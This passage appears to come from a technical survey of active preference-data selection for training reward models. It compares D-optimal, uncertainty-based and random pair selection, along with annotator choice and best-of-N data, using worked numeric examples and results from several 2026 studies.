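Suppose, as in the quality and length example, that the data provide information of 50 along the unit vector in the direction (1, 1) and 2 along the unit vector in the direction (1, −1). A pair with x = (1, 1) and margin 0 has xᵀH⁻¹x = 2/50 = 0.04 and w = 0.25, so its gain is log 1.01 = 0.010. A pair with x = (1, −1) and margin 2 has xᵀH⁻¹x = 2/2 = 1 and w = 0.105, so its gain is log 1.105 = 0.100. The second pair's gain is ten times as large as the first's, although its weight is less than half as large. The second pair remains the better choice until its margin reaches about 4.6.

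The difference is even greater by the A criterion. The first pair lowers the trace of H⁻¹ by 0.0002, and the second lowers it by 0.048, which is 240 times as much.

### Similar responses and lopsided comparisons

Responses that differ more give a larger x but usually also a larger margin, and so a smaller weight. If the direction of x is fixed and only its length varies, the margin m grows in proportion to the length and xᵀH⁻¹x grows with its square, so w xᵀH⁻¹x is proportional to m²σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). This is largest at a margin of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

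This trade-off disappears if θᵀx = 0, because the margin then stays at zero however large the difference is. The most useful pairs are often two responses that are about equally good for different reasons, such as one that is accurate but dry and one that is friendly but vague.

Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, chooses pairs by the weight alone, taking those with the smallest estimated margins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show how it can fail. They simulated 60 pairs with large margins and 40 with small ones, in 15 dimensions. The feature differences of the 40 close pairs all lay in one plane. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these close pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had determined the order of far fewer pairs than the other methods.

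### Tests on language-model features

Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal selection on reward models built from the embeddings of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each reward model was a small network with three hidden layers, and φ was the output of the last one. The training data were 40,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmless and helpful dialogue datasets, with ten responses each. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate pairs, selected 125 to 1,000 of them for labeling, and retrained the whole network.

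Finding the best subset of 20,000 pairs exactly is infeasible. One approximation is to include all the candidates and calculate how fast the determinant changes with each pair's share. This ranks the pairs by w xᵀH⁻¹x, where H is the information matrix for the whole pool, so pairs unlike the rest of the pool rank highly.

One study compared eight selection methods, including uncertainty sampling, picking the largest predicted reward differences, and maximizing the determinant without curvature weights. It measured how well each reward model ranked 500 new responses per prompt and how good the model's top choice was. Over five runs with different seeds, the two D-optimal methods, one of which also counted information from earlier rounds, gave the best and most stable results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped the D-optimal methods.

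Comparing responses to different prompts usually made labeling more efficient too. But another reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, and people may find such comparisons much harder.

### Choosing the annotator as well

Liu and colleagues choose both the pair to compare and the annotator who compares it. They give each annotator a reliability β for each topic, so the probability of a choice is σ(βm). A comparison adds β²σ(βm)(1 − σ(βm)) x xᵀ to the information.

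The most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. For a pair with a reward difference of 4, an annotator with reliability β = 2 provides information of 0.0013 times x xᵀ, while one with β = 0.5 provides 0.026 times x xᵀ, about 20 times as much. The reliable annotator almost always picks the better response, which reveals little about how much better it is. The other annotator's error rate varies noticeably with the size of the gap. But for two equally good responses, the reliable annotator is 16 times as informative.

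Liu and colleagues suggest that non-lawyers could therefore usefully judge legal answers. This follows only if the non-lawyers' mistakes fit the formula, with a known β. Mistakes from a shared misconception would bias the reward.

In a simulation with five features, the researchers chose 1,000 comparisons to label from 10,000 candidate pairs. They also tested the methods on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings that identifies each rater, using 3,072 features from Gemma 7B and a limit of 5,000 labels. They used each fitted reward model to pick one of two to four responses per prompt, then averaged the human scores of the chosen responses.

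| What the method selects | Parameter error, simulation | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, without curvature weights | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Neither (random choice) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both did best throughout, but it improved on random choice by only 0.5 to 1 point on PRISM. Choosing only the pairs did worse than random choice. In the simulations, every method's error was larger than 1.12, the length of the true parameter vector, so setting every parameter to zero would have been more accurate.

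The batch version picks the pairs with the largest individual gains, so it can select near-duplicates. If w xᵀH⁻¹x = 4, the first copy of a pair adds log 5 = 1.61, but a second adds only log(9/5) = 0.59. In the simulation, increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 cut the running time from 1,001 to 18 seconds but raised the determinant of the estimate's covariance by about two thirds.

### When only the order matters

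A D-optimal design can use labels on preferences that are already settled. If a margin is estimated at 2 ± 1, its sign is clear, although its size is not. An estimate of 0.1 ± 0.3 is more precise, but we still can't tell which response is better. Zhao and Jun therefore select the pair for which the half-width of the confidence interval exceeds the estimated margin by the most.

They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are d pairs with unrelated features, all with margin 1 except one with a small margin ε. To order every pair correctly, a rule that picks the most uncertain margin needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule needs d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200.

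Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on Anthropic's dialogue data with frozen features from Gemma 2 2B. Their rule was the most accurate overall. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. They say D-optimal selection stalled because it ignores the labels, but their formula for it includes weights computed from the current fit, which depends on the labels. Collecting labels for preferences that were already settled would also explain the stall. When the reward models chose among eight responses, their rule's advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some confidence intervals for the rule's improvements over other methods included zero.

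Many developers generate N responses, ask for the best one, and pair it with a random other response or the worst one, rather than selecting pairs from a list. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such data. If the rejected response is a separate random draw, a response that beats a share F of all draws gets a reward of about (N − 1) log F, plus a constant. These rewards rank the responses correctly, but the margins depend on N. The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8.

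Large margins make the order easier to learn from few labels. But with a large N, the winners all come from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck. They count choosing the best of eight responses as one label, although it takes a person longer than judging a pair.

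When both responses come from the same N draws, the higher-reward response wins every comparison in their model. The data are then separated, so the fit needs a limit on the rewards.

### Directions that the policy will use

D-optimality values information equally in every direction, including directions that will never affect the policy's choices. For a log-linear policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β, a small error Δ in the reward parameters costs about ΔᵀVΔ/(2β) in penalized reward. Here V is the covariance of the features under the best policy, averaged over prompts. Averaging over label noise gives

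tr(VH⁻¹)/(2β).

If V is the identity matrix, minimizing this is A-optimality. But if the best policy's responses vary only along (1, 1), the pair with x = (1, −1) in the worked example has no value, and the pair with x = (1, 1) is the better choice.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss of a DPO policy, and these bounds also have a trace form. Han, Goyal and Ma use the bounds to choose pairs from a large pool of responses before anyone labels them, which suits companies that send out annotation work in batches. They report that, on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, their designs need fewer labels than common selection rules.

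The approximation holds only when errors are small. In the earlier four-response example, the best policy never chose a₁, but one misleading comparison raised a₁'s fitted reward enough for the greedy policy to choose it. A design based only on the best policy's responses could leave such a mistake uncorrected.

### Unknown weights, moving features and noisy labels

The curvature weights depend on θ, which has to be estimated from the labels. Before there are any labels, the natural choice is θ = 0, which gives every pair the same weight. Later one can use the current fit, but an overconfident fit may give too little weight to the pairs whose labels would correct it. For example, a pair with an estimated margin of 4 gets a weight of 0.018 even if its true margin is zero. Averaging the weight over the plausible margins reduces this problem. If the standard error of that pair's margin is 3,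 its average weight is about 0.06.

This may be why the curvature weights helped Liu and colleagues in the simulation but not on PRISM. With 3,072 features and at most 5,000 labels, there are fewer than two comparisons per feature, so the data are probably separable. The size of the fitted margins then depends mostly on how the fit is constrained.

Choosing pairs based on earlier labels also complicates the statistical analysis, because many confidence bounds assume a fixed set of pairs. Zhao and Jun prove their main guarantee for an algorithm that ends by collecting a fresh label for every pair it selected.

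In a neural reward model, retraining also changes the features. A pair that filled a gap in the old features may be redundant in the new ones, so the developer has to recompute H each time. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing x with the gradient of the margin and approximating the resulting matrix, but they have no guarantee for this case.

Pairs with unusual features give the largest gain, but they may be harder to judge. If annotators have reliability β = 0.5 on the pair with x = (1, −1) and margin 2, its gain falls from 0.100 to 0.048, which is still well above 0.010. But fitting such labels with β = 1 gives an estimated margin of 1 instead of 2, however many labels there are.

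### Random selection as a competitor

Random selection needs no extra computation, and active methods don't always outperform it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active method in online DPO, where each batch of responses comes from the current policy. The method selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated margins. On a set of general instructions, with GPT-5 as both annotator and judge, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time with random pairs and 49.0% with the active method. Each round took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, though this difference matters less when people supply the labels.

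Active selection prevented some failures. When a two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned harmlessness from one reward model, its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs and hardly changed with active selection. But when a Llama model was trained on general instructions with another reward model, its average accuracy fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random pairs. Each average covers only three runs, and results varied widely between runs.

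Oh and colleagues attribute the result to strong pretrained models and to the variety in the policy's own responses. The selection rule probably also contributed, because pairs with the largest margins have the smallest curvature weights. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, picking the pairs with the largest reward differences did worse than D-optimal selection. The negative result therefore doesn't show that D-optimal selection would fail in online DPO. Oh and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters and leave open whether active selection helps at 70 billion or more.
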